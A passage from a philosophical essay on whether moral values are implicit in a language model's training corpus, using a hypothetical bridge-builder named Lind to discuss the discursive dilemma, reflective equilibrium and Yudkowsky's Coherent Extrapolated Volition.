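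Someone who has written both sentence 9 and sentence 10 is therefore committed to blaming Lind, even if they have never thought about it. In this sense, a person's words can contain a value that the person hasn't stated. The writer can still avoid the commitment by withdrawing one of the sentences, and may well do so after seeing what they imply.

But a commitment belongs to a person, and a training corpus has millions of writers. If one person wrote sentence 9 and another wrote sentence 10, neither is committed to the conclusion. Pooling their views can even produce a value that most of them reject. Suppose three readers agree that Lind was wrong only if both of the following claims are true:

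| Reader | The nets would probably have saved the builders | It is wrong to refuse anything that would probably save lives | Lind was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abel's daughter | yes | yes | yes |
| Berg's son | yes | no | no |
| Cole's nephew | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each reader is consistent, and each claim has majority support, but most of the readers don't blame Lind. A model that learned the majority's principles and reasoned perfectly from them would blame Lind, while one that learned the majority's verdicts would contradict those principles. Philosophers and lawyers call this the discursive dilemma, and more text from the same three people would not remove it.

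### What they would accept on reflection

People also change their principles when they see what those principles imply. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls called the state someone reaches by adjusting general principles and judgements about particular cases until they fit together "reflective equilibrium". Suppose a writer thinks it wrong to refuse anything that would probably save lives, but sees nothing wrong with allowing cars to go faster than walking pace. Lower speed limits would save lives, so the writer has to revise one of these views. They might narrow the principle to precautions that require little sacrifice.

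The narrower principle is a value that the writer had never stated and that their earlier words didn't entail. They reached it by rejecting something they had said. It is implicit only in the sense that their own reflection leads to it, and someone else who started from the same two opinions might have decided that fast cars were wrong after all. On the narrower principle, the verdict on Lind also depends on the price of the nets, which isn't in the original eight sentences.

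Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, took this idea much further in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. It should do so only to the extent that their wishes would then agree. On this view, what people have written is only evidence of values that are implicit in the people themselves.

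If Yudkowsky's proposal is read as an account of what a text contains, the result depends almost entirely on the extraction procedure. The resources *B* must be enough to work out how billions of people would develop. The background *K* must specify which changes count as improvements, which is itself a question of value. An extrapolation that makes people more devout may give a quite different result from one that makes them more sceptical, and people disagree about which they want to be. But Yudkowsky was proposing what an AI should aim for, and that aim may be reasonable even if no text settles the result.

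One objection is that web text contains every moral outlook, so reflection could start from any of them and arrive at almost any value. This is a sound objection to the strong claim that a value is implicit in the corpus if some coherent selection of its sentences supports it. By that standard, both blaming Lind and praising Lind's thrift are implicit in web text.

The cautious alternative is to count a value as implicit only if every reasonable selection supports it. This resembles Rescher and Manor's treatment of contradictory data and Yudkowsky's condition that people's wishes agree. It requires a standard for which selections are reasonable, since every cruelty has probably been defended in print. It doesn't require a single correct morality, and some values would probably meet this condition. For example, hardly anyone who thought about the Tarn Bridge would conclude that the three deaths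 counted for nothing against the price of the nets.

That is much weaker than saying that Lind was wrong. People who agree that the deaths mattered can still disagree about whether the builders had accepted the danger, whether other designers of the time bought nets, and how much an employer has to spend to prevent an accident. The first two are questions of fact that better records could answer, but the last is not. A developer who trained a model to blame Lind would have to choose an answer to that last question, even if other people wrote every sentence in the training data.
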